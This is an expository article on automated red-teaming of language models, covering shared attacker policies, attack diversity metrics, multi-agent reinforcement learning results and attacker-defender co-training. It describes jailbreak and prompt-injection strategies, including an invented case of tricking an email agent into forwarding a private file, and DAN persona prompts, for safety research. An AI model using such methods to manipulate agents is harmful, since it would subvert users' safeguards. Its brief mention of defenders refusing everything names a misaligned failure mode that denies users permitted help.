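# Training one shared policy for automated red-teaming, and the diversity of the attacks it finds

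## What it means for many attackers to share one policy

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points before someone hostile does. An attack on an AI system is usually text, such as a request worded to make a chatbot drop its safety rules (a jailbreak), or an instruction planted in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user (a prompt injection). People first wrote these attacks by hand, and still do. Automated red-teaming uses a second AI system, usually a language model, to write thousands of attacks while a program checks which ones worked. The model that writes the attacks is called the attacker, and the model it attacks is called the target, or the defender if it is also being trained to resist.

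Automated red-teaming often runs many attempts in parallel, with one model writing all of them. "Shared-policy red-teaming" describes this arrangement but is not an established name. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. A language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine that rule, so attackers with the same parameters have the same policy. The arrangement is efficient and often very good at breaking targets, but it tends to find one exploit and repeat it several thousand times.

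### Why one good attack is not enough

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives two purposes for automated red-teaming: evaluating models and training them to be safer. Variety in the attacks matters for both, for somewhat different reasons.

An evaluation before release should turn up a model's failures while its developer can still fix them. An intruder needs only one attack that works, so a target is only as robust as its resistance to the kind of attack it handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write this as an inequality. Let C be the set of all classes of attack, S the classes that an evaluation actually tries, and R(c) the target's survival rate against the best attacker confined to class c. Then

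min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C,

and an evaluation that leaves out the weakest class overstates robustness, however hard it pushes on the rest. They cite a case where the gap was large. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one particular technique. The unrestricted search had evidently not got everything out of that technique.

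In adversarial training, developers collect successful attacks and train the next model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke the model in 68.75% of training attempts and RL-Hammer in 33.39%, but PISmith's attacks were the worse training data. After adversarial training on them, the strongest of three unseen attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Both attackers had narrowed to similar strategies, so this is stronger evidence that success rate is a poor guide to training value than that variety is a good guide. Damianakis and Psounis cite more direct evidence about variety. Adding machine-written attacks that clustered on two templates to a defender's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks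 from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### One turn of the training loop

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in a form that still fits newer systems.

1. A goal. The attacker receives something to make the target do, such as reveal private data or give advice that its rules forbid. In Beutel and colleagues' system a language model drafts the goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success.
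2. An attack. The attacker's policy gives a probability to every text it could write, and the attacker draws one text according to those probabilities.
3. A response. The target reads the attack and answers or, if it is an agent, acts.
4. A score. A judge (a classifier, a rule-checking program or another language model) decides whether the target failed. The score becomes the attacker's reward.
5. An update. A learning algorithm changes the attacker's parameters so that attacks with good scores become more probable and the others less.

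A transcript is the record of one attempt, including the attack, the response and the score. A single update can draw on many transcripts. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had one model write 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours before each training job, which produced 1,536 transcripts. The learning algorithm was GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. Some systems add steps. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, check every attack before scoring it and give zero reward if it relies on powers a real intruder would not have. They also update the defender along with the attacker.

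### Three separate decisions about sharing

Developers can share parameters, share transcripts, or share the finished attacker, and these are separate decisions.

Parameter sharing means that several agents act from the same learned parameters. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define its full form as a single neural network that represents every agent's policy, and they trace the idea to a 1993 paper by Tan. Sharing is useful mainly because it gives the network more training data. As *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) points out, every agent's experience goes into the same network, so the training batch grows with the number of agents. In red-teaming, He and colleagues note, a shared policy also spreads the work of exploration over many tasks, whereas a search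 that starts afresh on each task can need hundreds of runs of the target every time.

Experience sharing means that agents learn from one another's transcripts, whether or not they share parameters. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained models from different families side by side, each with its own parameters, and let them exchange results. In one variant, a model learns from a peer's answer only when it has failed on a problem that the peer solved. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) did something similar across a network of machines, each of which keeps its own model and draws on attempts made by the others. Both papers are about general language-model training rather than attacks, but they show that models can share experience without sharing parameters.

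During training, agents that share one set of parameters learn from all the transcripts, whether or not anyone planned it, because every transcript in the update changes the same parameters. But they may well not have access to each other's transcripts while they are writing.

A policy can also be shared at deployment. Once training is over, a developer can use the finished attacker against one target or a hundred. Wallace and colleagues want a "drop-in" red-teamer for any target, including models that do not exist yet. This choice does not depend on how the attacker was made. AutoPI, for instance, needs no training because it prompts an ordinary language model to work through a published list of techniques. A hundred developers could still run it, and they would then all depend on the same list.

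### Sixteen attempts are sixteen agents

Tava's 16 attacks on a single behaviour count as 16 homogeneous agents, even though they are samples from one model. Terry and colleagues call agents homogeneous if reordering them would not change the game, which requires that they have the same possible actions, the same possible observations and the same reward. Each of Tava's attacks starts from the same prompt, which names the behaviour and presents the work as an authorised safety evaluation. Each can be any text up to the same length limit, and the target answers each one separately. An attack earns 1 if the target fails and 0 if it does not. This is full parameter sharing, because one set of parameters produces all 16 attacks.

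The set-up has no agent indication, an input that identifies which agent a shared policy is acting for. Terry and colleagues formalise this by adding the agent's number i to its observation ω, so that the policy receives the pair (ω, i). They prove that a single policy can then be optimal for every agent, even where the agents need to behave differently. Tava's prompt contains no such number, so attempts 3 and 11 have identical inputs and therefore identical probabilities over attacks.

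Identical probabilities are not identical attacks, of course, since each attempt is a separate random draw. But chance is a poor substitute for an allocation of tasks. Suppose 16 strategies would all work, and the policy gives each of them a probability of 1/16, as even a spread as possible. Sixteen independent draws then cover on average

16 × (1 − (15/16)^16) ≈ 10.3

of the strategies, and the remaining draws are repeats. Sixteen agents with different numbers in their inputs could cover all 16. An uneven policy does worse. If it puts 95% on one strategy and 5% on another, the chance that all 16 attempts miss the rarer one is 0.95^16, or about 44%.

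### Three routes to a single exploit

A group of attackers can all end up using the same exploit for several largely unrelated reasons, and fixing one of these causes may not affect the others.

The policy may be unable to divide the work. Without agent indication, it can send one attempt towards role play and another towards disguised text only by chance, and in some cooperative games this provably keeps a team from its best joint result. An agent number in the prompt would remove the obstacle, and access to earlier attempts might too. Beutel and colleagues have their attacker write a sequence of attacks, each conditioned on the ones before, so the fifth attempt has a different input from the first.

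The reward may also not encourage the policy to divide the work. A reward for success alone is 1 for both the first and the thousandth use of a trick. Beutel and colleagues write that reinforcement learning on such a reward leads the attacker to repeat nearly identical attacks. Agent indication does not solve this, because it makes a division of labour possible without rewarding it. Even sixteen separate networks could each settle on the easiest exploit. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists precedents outside red-teaming, including the finding that training language models on human feedback makes their output less varied. The choice of target also matters. Wallace and colleagues often saw attackers collapse onto a narrow class of strategies when they trained against a single defender.

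Focusing on success can reduce the number of distinct vulnerabilities a search finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A search that only exploited what had already worked found 24 distinct vulnerabilities and succeeded in 45.5% of attempts, while one that only explored found 81 and succeeded in 40.0%.

The remaining route is through deployment, where every user runs the same attacker and so misses the same weaknesses. This can happen even if the attacker's output is highly varied, because any attacker will have some weaknesses it never finds. Suppose three developers' models share a weakness that any given attacker has a 30% chance of being unable to find. The chance that all three developers miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%, if they use three independent attackers, and 30% if they use the same one. Real attackers are not independent, because their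 makers train them on much the same text, so the benefit of using several is presumably smaller.

There is also some evidence that drawing attacks from few sources does less harm than one might fear, at least for detection. *AgentRedBench* (2026) trained a guard, a model that detects planted instructions, on attacks by two Anthropic models and tested it on attacks by models from two other companies. The guard caught 85.5% of the attacks from GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those from Gemini-3-flash. However, the new attackers worked from the benchmark's existing scenarios, so the test changed the attacking models more than the attacks' goals.

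### What a success rate counts

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, for which a judge rules that the target failed. An invented example shows how it works and what it omits.

Suppose five attacks are meant to get an email-reading agent to forward a private file, and four of them succeed. One looks like an entry in a program's log, one is a chatty note from a colleague, one is in French, one is a numbered memo, and one is a terse line at the foot of an invoice. They share almost no words, but all five use the same strategy of making the agent believe that its user's task is finished and a new one has begun.

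The success rate is 80% if counted by attempts, as in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), and 100% if counted by goals, because there was one goal and at least one attack reached it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often mix such figures. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This is 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392, a sample count used in one well-known study. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very random setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

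The judge is a further source of trouble. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge is right in 80% of cases on each. The judge overcounts failures on one target and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

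Correcting for all this still leaves variety out. The five invented attacks would score the same 80% if they used five different strategies.

### Measuring variety

Word overlap is the simplest measure of diversity. Self-BLEU, the usual version, averages how much each text's words or word sequences reappear in the others. *PersonaTeaming* uses single words and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means more variety. If a fifth of the words in each of the five invented attacks reappear in the rest, the set scores 0.8 and looks diverse, even though all five attacks share one idea.

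Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the diversity score is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) over all pairs. Tava then divides this score by the untrained attacker's score to measure how much of the initial diversity remains after training. Embedding distance should handle synonyms better, but language, topic and format also affect embeddings, so the invented set would probably still score as fairly diverse. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the general point that varied embeddings don't guarantee variety in attack style or kind of harm. Beutel and colleagues describe two attacks on different topics that both ask for a satirical opinion piece, and they found that one earlier method scored well on such metrics even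 though its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

The length of the attacks also distorts the measured diversity. Before any training, Tava found an average distance of 0.239 to 0.261 among the shortest third of attack pairs and 0.196 to 0.208 among the longest third. An attacker that only starts writing longer attacks will therefore look less diverse than it is.

Researchers have studied the difference between varied wording and varied content. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers wrote sets of responses. The wording varied in every set, but the content varied only in some. The five attacks follow the same pattern. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found little agreement between measures of form and measures of content.

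One can also count strategies directly. A person or a model labels each attack with its main strategy, and the evenness of the labels gives the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the share of attacks that use strategy k. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) converts this into an effective number of strategies, 2^H. Four strategies in equal use give 4. If one of the four takes 97% of the attacks and the others 1% each, the figure drops to about 1.2. For the invented set it is exactly 1, the right answer.

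The labels are the weak point. Giving each attack one label is a simplification, because the typical hand-picked template in the taxonomy behind AutoPI combines three techniques. The count also depends on how finely the list divides attacks, and that taxonomy has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A strategy missing from the list has no label of its own. Damianakis and Psounis report the share of entries with at least one successful attack, which makes different attackers comparable but counts an entry with one lucky success the same as an entry with a thousand successes.

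Coverage of held-out attacks comes closest to what a developer wants to know. To measure it, a researcher trains a defender on one method's attacks and then tests it against another's. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) pairs each attack with a stock refusal, fine-tunes the target on the pairs, and measures how often a different method's attacks still succeed. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that defenders trained on its attacks blocked the other methods, while in most cases more than 30% of its own attacks got past defenders trained against those methods. A defender trained on the five invented attacks might learn to ignore false claims that a task is over but still obey a forged order from an administrator.

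The test measures both how varied the attacks are and how the defender learns, and the two are hard to separate. For example, a defender that has learned to refuse nearly everything will do well against any held-out set. Measuring coverage, the share of the target's distinct weaknesses that a set of attacks finds, would require a complete list of those weaknesses. A held-out set includes only the ones that some other method has already found.

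## What parameter sharing does to diversity in cooperative games

Attackers that share one policy and receive identical inputs cannot coordinate which attacks each one tries. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several agents learning in one environment, have worked on this problem for years, mostly in games where the whole team earns a common reward. These games, which include StarCraft battles and simulated warehouses, are useful here even though they differ greatly from attacks on language models. Researchers can work out exactly what a shared policy cannot do in a small game, and can use a larger one to see what it can do but fails to learn.

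### Why agents share parameters

Besides pooling every agent's experience, sharing cuts the number of parameters to train, since ten agents with one network have a tenth as many as ten with separate networks. Sharing can also greatly improve results. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft maps, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Sharing had the higher median win rate on every map. The gap was small on an easy map (100% against 99.1%) and large on a hard one, MMM2 (90.6% against 13.0%).

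All this assumes that one agent's experience is useful to another. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, give the example of robots running a restaurant. Cooks would waste effort if each learned separately how to chop vegetables, but cooks and waiters have little to teach each other. The paper attributes the success of indiscriminate sharing mainly to test environments in which all agents have similar observations and rewards. Sharing also did best in the paper's own runs on MMM2, and the researchers suspect this is partly because the units there need to act alike, for example by all shooting at the same enemy. The members of a red team need to act differently from one another if they are to cover a wide range of attacks.

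The StarCraft evidence is also mixed. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that individual or agent-specific policies improved on PPO in many scenarios from the same benchmark and a football simulator.

### Two agents and two exploits

Suppose two attackers face a target with two exploits, A and B. The team earns 1 if it tries both and 0 otherwise, and neither attacker knows what the other is doing. If they share a policy and have the same input, both pick A with the same probability p. They succeed when one picks A and the other picks B, which has probability

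p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

The squared term is never negative, so the team succeeds at most half the time, and it reaches that rate when p = 1/2. If the policy always picks the same exploit, the team never succeeds.

This is the XOR game, and Fu and colleagues use the same calculation to prove that a shared policy cannot be optimal in it. Separate policies can be optimal, since one agent can always pick A and the other always B, and they also prove that ordinary gradient training can find such a pair. If the agents pick A with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its slope in p is 1 − 2q. If q is slightly below one half, training raises p. Once p is above one half, the slope in q is negative and training lowers q further, so a small initial difference grows until one agent picks A and the other picks B. With a shared policy the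 slope is 2 − 4p, so training moves p back to one half from either side.

Separate parameters do not help every algorithm. In value decomposition, a popular family of methods, each agent learns scores for its own actions, and the team's best plan is for every agent to take its top-scoring action. If the first agent scores A above B, the method has to treat the plan where that agent takes B as inferior, although it earns the same reward. If both agents score A and B equally, the method rates all four combinations equally. Fu and colleagues prove that this failure occurs whether or not the agents share networks. The failure should not affect attackers trained with GRPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

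For larger teams the shared policy's best result gets worse quickly. Let n agents face n exploits, with a reward only if they try all of them, and let the shared policy pick exploit k with probability p(k). There are n! ways to assign the exploits to the agents, and each has probability p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n). Probabilities that sum to 1 have the largest product when they are all equal, so the best possible success rate is

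n! / nⁿ.

That is 50% for two agents, 22.2% for three, 9.4% for four and 0.24% for eight. Separate policies, or one policy that receives each agent's number, can reach 100% at any team size.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a different game, with an even number n of agents and two actions. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy chooses at random and earns, on average, 2/2ⁿ of the maximum reward, which is 12.5% for four agents and 0.003% for sixteen.

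The exponential gap depends on this game's requirement that particular agents end up on the same side. If any even split earned the reward, sixteen agents choosing at random would succeed 19.6% of the time, because 12,870 of the 65,536 possible outcomes are even splits. So these proofs show how bad the shared policy's result can get, and a shared policy may well do much better on a realistic task.

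Agents can also break the tie without permanent numbers. Fu and colleagues let them choose in turn, each observing the choices already made, and a single policy can then learn every possible division of the work. Beutel and colleagues' attacker similarly sees its previous attacks when it writes a new one. Two agents could also each draw a random number that the other can observe, and whichever drew the higher number would take exploit A. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) tested a method based on structured random masking in larger versions of the XOR game. The method succeeded every time in the configurations it had trained on, and so did an older method in which agents choose in a fixed order.

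### Able to differ, but not learning to

Agent indication removes the limit in principle. In the two-exploit game, the policy only has to pick A when its input contains a 1 and B when it contains a 2.

Terry and colleagues prove the general case by construction. They start with an optimal policy for each agent and combine these into a single policy that takes the agent's number as input and acts as that agent's own policy would. They describe the result as enabling convergence to optimal policies, but the construction shows only that a suitable shared policy exists, not that training will find it.

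A small extension of the two-exploit game shows how training can stall. Suppose each agent's probability of picking A is a logistic function of a score, which is w + v for agent 1 and w − v for agent 2. Here w is the agents' shared preference and v is the effect of the agent number. If v = 0, the two agents' gradients on v cancel exactly for any value of w, so a policy that ignores the agent number gets no gradient toward using it. Any nonzero v grows, so a little noise is enough to start the process in this toy game. In a large network, however, the agent number is one small input among many, and the same parameters have to serve every agent.

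Christianos and colleagues tested giving a shared network each agent's number, using a game designed for the purpose. Agents have to reach a landmark of their own colour but cannot see what colour they are. This is easy with separate networks, because each agent learns to go to one place. The shared network with agent numbers had all the information it needed, yet with ten agents its performance fell sharply once there were three colours. In case the network was too small to hold several behaviours, they enlarged it in proportion to the number of colours, but it still failed to learn the task. They conjecture that an update that helps one agent interferes with what the network has learned for another.

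Their wider results are more mixed. The table gives the best total reward for each arrangement (higher is better, so −374 is better than −398). The "grouped" column shows their own method.

| Task | Separate networks | Grouped | One network with agent numbers | One network without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 5 colours | −398 | −374 | −948 | −1,423 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, 2 colours | 0.33 | 32.27 | 21.30 | 1.03 |
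| StarCraft MMM2, 10 units, 3 types | 72 | 179 | 168 | 129 |

Giving the shared network each agent's number helped in all three tasks. Separate networks clearly did better than this only on the landmark task, where agents get constant feedback. In the warehouse, a robot earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf of the right colour, and robots with separate networks almost never did.

### Sharing part of the policy

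Researchers have tried several compromises between one network and many. They differ in what decides where the agents should diverge.

Selective parameter sharing, the grouped method in the table, sorts the agents into groups before training. The agents first take random actions. An encoder then converts each agent's number, its only input, into a short code, and a decoder uses that code with an observation and an action to predict the agent's reward and next observation. The code can help only by capturing how that agent differs from the others, so agents with similar codes face similar tasks. A clustering algorithm groups agents by their codes, and each group shares one network. In the tests, the groups matched the real agent types. Making too few groups lowered the reward, but making too many did little harm.

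This method would not help attackers that have the same goal. Their observations and rewards follow identical rules, so the method would put them all in one group, and they would share a single policy again. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that agents with identical rewards can need different roles, and leave that problem to future work.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pay agents to be different. Their method, CDS, scores each action by adding a shared estimate of its value to an estimate private to the agent, and a penalty keeps the private part small unless it is useful. CDS also adds a reward based on the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ (the record of what it observed and did):

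I(τ; identity) = H(τ) − H(τ | identity).

H is Shannon entropy, here of the trajectory. In the two-exploit game, if both agents choose at random, H(τ) is 1 bit, but knowing which agent is acting does not help predict its choice, so the mutual information is 0. If one agent always picks A and the other always picks B, H(τ) is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is also 1 bit. Mutual information therefore distinguishes division of labour from randomness, which entropy alone cannot do.

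One demonstration had four agents, a central room and four outer rooms with food in them. The agents learned to spread out, relying mostly on their private estimates to choose a room and on the shared estimate to find food once inside. CDS also beat the earlier methods on three football tasks and four very hard StarCraft maps, and roughly matched them on two easier maps.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On one football task, they replaced the private estimates with an input telling the shared network each player's identity, and kept the diversity reward. This version performed worse than QPLEX, the existing algorithm that CDS builds on. The same change hurt performance much less on a StarCraft map. Removing the penalty on private estimates hurt performance on both, so letting players differ without limit was harmful too. In football, at least,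 an identity input and a reward for using it were not enough without some separate parameters.

In red-teaming, two attackers could earn an identity reward while using the same strategy, if one always wrote in French and the other always wrote numbered memos. The reward would encourage different strategies only if the trajectory recorded the strategy in some form.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the amount of diversity directly. Their method, DiCo, needs no extra reward. Each agent's policy for an observation o is a common part plus a rescaled private part:

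policy of agent i = common(o) + (D / d) × private_i(o).

Diversity here is the average distance between two agents' action distributions. D is the diversity the researcher wants, and d is the diversity of the private parts before rescaling. The common part cancels in a comparison of two agents, and rescaling multiplies every distance by D/d, so the average distance becomes D.

In one experiment, four agents started at the same point with four pieces of food around them. Agents with D = 0 moved as a group and ate one piece at a time. Agents with some unshared parts and no set level of diversity did better, but at the end of training two of them sometimes still went for the same piece. Agents with a high D divided the food best and learned to do so faster.

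In a game of tag, two chasers whose policies had private components settled at a diversity of 0.3 and ran after the target, much as identical chasers did. When Bettini and colleagues set D to 0.6, the chasers learned to mark and trap the target, and their reward almost doubled. Allowing the chasers to differ was evidently not enough to get them out of an easy, mediocre strategy.

More diversity is not always better. A lower D helped in another of the paper's tasks, so someone has to choose the value by knowing the task or by trying several. DiCo also requires continuous actions, such as the force on a simulated robot. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a language-model attacker could not use the method without substantial changes.

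### Separate networks that learn from the same experience

Sharing experience without sharing parameters is a different sort of compromise. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent its own network but train each network on all the agents' trajectories. Agent 1 cannot treat agent 2's experience quite as its own, because agent 2 was following a different policy. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each borrowed action by

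(probability that agent 1 would take it) / (probability that agent 2 took it).

If agent 1 would take an action 10% of the time and agent 2 took it 40% of the time, the weight is 0.25.

In the hardest warehouse task, with four robots, this experience-sharing method averaged 24.0 deliveries per episode, compared with 13.8 for separate networks that learned only from their own experience and 9.5 for a single shared network. In a chase where at least two predators had to corner the prey together, only the experience-sharing method learned to do it. The shared network gave all agents an identical policy, so the comparison does not show how well agent indication would have done.

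Most of the weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, though, which Christianos and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents' policies were similar but not identical. They attribute the remaining differences to the networks' random starting values and to a term in the training objective that rewards each agent separately for varied behaviour. This small divergence was enough to keep warehouse robots out of each other's way, but it may not be enough for attackers that are supposed to find different weaknesses, since every attacker would also be learning from whichever exploit worked first.

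### Shared and separate parameters in language-model agents

Parameter sharing is also the predominant approach for language-model agents, according to *Stronger-MAS* (2025). One model plays every role, and its role is specified in the prompt, which is a text form of agent indication. The training framework *UnityMAS-O* (2026) supports full, partial and no sharing. Separate models encourage specialisation but need more memory and computation. With full sharing, the system can still calculate a different reward for each role.

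In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics or coding in three workflows. In the first, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back. In the second, three voters answer and an aggregator decides. In the third, an orchestrator plans for three workers, and a synthesiser combines their solutions. For each workflow, they compared training one adapter (a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model) for all roles with training one for each type of role. This required 36 training runs, each with a single random seed.

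Separate adapters learned faster than a shared one and usually reached a higher peak, but at least in this study, much of their apparent advantage came from how the training objective weighted outputs. The objective averaged over the tokens in each output, so a short verdict counted as much as a solution many times its length. The roles that wrote verdicts or final answers therefore got more than their share of the gradient, and the roles that did the solving learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues changed this weighting, the shared adapter matched the speed and peak of the separate ones. It also showed their main fault, a decline in accuracy later in training.

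*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found a pattern closer to the one in games. In its experiments with a searcher and a generator trained on an 8-billion-parameter model, a shared adapter was slightly ahead early on, but separate adapters then overtook it and the gap kept growing. The paper attributes this to the roles benefiting from each other's training at first, then interfering with each other as they specialise.

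These experiments measured accuracy, not variety, and mostly compared roles with different jobs. Red-team attempts at the same goal are more like Zeng and colleagues' three voters, which all do the same job. The voters shared an adapter even in the runs with separate parameters, so the study did not test whether giving each voter its own parameters would make their reasoning differ.

### What carries over to red-teaming

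A red-teaming prompt normally includes a goal, which acts as agent indication. Tava's attacker could in principle have used role play for one harmful behaviour and disguised text for another. A system prompt that assigned each attempt a technique or a persona would also distinguish attempts at the same behaviour. The landmark and football experiments suggest that these cues may not be enough to make attacks diverse, because a shared policy can have the information it needs to behave differently and still not learn to.

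The bigger difference is that the XOR game rewards joint coverage, whereas most attackers get a reward for each attack that works, whatever the other attempts did. Suppose exploit A works with probability a and exploit B with probability b. An attempt that picks A with probability p has an average reward of pa + (1 − p)b, which has slope a − b in p. If A works even slightly more often than B, training pushes p towards 1, rather than towards one half as in the XOR game.

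So the XOR limit does not explain why an attacker would collapse onto one exploit. A shared policy that maximised the joint reward would spread its attempts evenly and lose reward only when some of them overlapped. One would expect collapse from individual rewards, and attackers with separate parameters would have the same incentive to collapse.

For an attacker that did earn its reward for coverage, the limit would also be milder than n!/nⁿ suggests, because finding most of the weaknesses is worth nearly as much as finding all of them. Sixteen evenly spread attempts already find about 10 of 16 working strategies, and covering all 16 takes on average

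16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

attempts, where perfect coordination would take 16. If each attempt costs a few cents, that is a tolerable price. An uneven policy is much more expensive. A strategy with a probability of 0.1% takes 1,000 attempts on average to appear even once.

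## Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO, which train attacker and defender together

An attacker rewarded for each success drifts towards whichever exploit works best, and against a fixed target that exploit keeps working throughout training. In co-training, the defender learns from the attacks at the same time, so the best exploit should stop working and the attacker should have to find another. Three systems have tried this: Self-RedTeam from the University of Washington, AdvGame from Meta and AdvGRPO from Microsoft. The Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO papers reach rather different conclusions about the variety of attacks.

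### What a moving target can do

In the previous section's example, exploit A works with probability a and exploit B works with probability b. Training pushes the attacker towards A whenever a is larger than b. A defender that learns from these attacks lowers a, and once a falls below b, the same training pushes the attacker towards B.

What happens after that depends on whether the defender can keep both exploits closed. If it can, the attacker works through its exploits one after another until none are left. Suppose instead that the defender's capacity is limited, and that it spends a share q on guarding against A and the rest on B. A then works with probability a(1 − q) and B with probability bq. Neither side has a reason to change when q = a/(a + b) and the attacker picks A with probability

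p = b/(a + b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the attacker uses A, the stronger exploit, only 40% of the time, because the defender guards against it more heavily.

In the first case, the attacks vary over the course of training but may be narrow at any given moment. In the second, they are varied at equilibrium, although simple gradient training tends to circle such an equilibrium rather than settle on it. A defender that trains throughout can benefit from variety over time, provided it still resists the earlier exploits. A developer who uses the finished attacker on another model gets only the variety that remains at the end of training.

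There is decent evidence that training against a learning attacker produces a better defender. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained AdvGame's defender once against a learning attacker and once against one that had learned only the right output format. They tested both defenders on WildJailbreak, whose prompts use tactics from real users' conversations, and on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without rules. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the defender trained with the learning attacker, compared with 16.6% against the other defender. On DAN, the rates were 10.3% and 15.0%. Paulus and colleagues think the learning attacker's prompts were more diverse and more challenging, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of diversity and difficulty.

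### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one set of model parameters for both attacker and defender. A later system by Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, does the same. The prompt determines which role the model plays.

In each round, the attacker receives a request and rewrites it. It should make a harmful request stealthier without changing its aim, and make a harmless request look dangerous while keeping it harmless. The same model then receives the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model labels whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

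The core of the game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. The defender gains by giving harmless answers, and by refusing harmful requests while complying with harmless ones. The attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, which stops the defender from refusing everything. Outside this core, both roles earn a smaller reward for following the output format, and the attacker earns another if its rewrite matches the original request in being harmful or harmless.

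Each role also writes its reasoning before its public text, and its opponent sees only the public text. The attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can work out the real purpose of a request.

Self-RedTeam trains one set of parameters on two opposite rewards, so it normalises the attacker's and defender's rewards separately, comparing attacks with attacks and answers with answers. If it compared every output with a joint average while the defender was winning most rounds, nearly every answer would look good and nearly every attack bad, whatever their quality. The Self-RedTeam paper describes separate normalisation as critical.

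Paulus and colleagues still object to sharing parameters. They argue that it can mix up the two objectives, make the attacks less diverse, or produce an attacker that refuses to attack. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks under the right prompt is therefore unsafe as a defender. This last point seems right for any model that the public can prompt, since a user could supply the attacker's instructions. But jailbreak benchmarks measure other weaknesses, and Self-RedTeam's defenders did improve on those benchmarks.

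### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Self-RedTeam includes a theorem that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium of its game with the attacker. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. In this game, the payoff r is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, with 0 for a bare refusal. The defender tries to raise r and the attacker tries to lower it.

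The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's payoff to −1, so the equilibrium payoff would have to be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair of policies is not an equilibrium.

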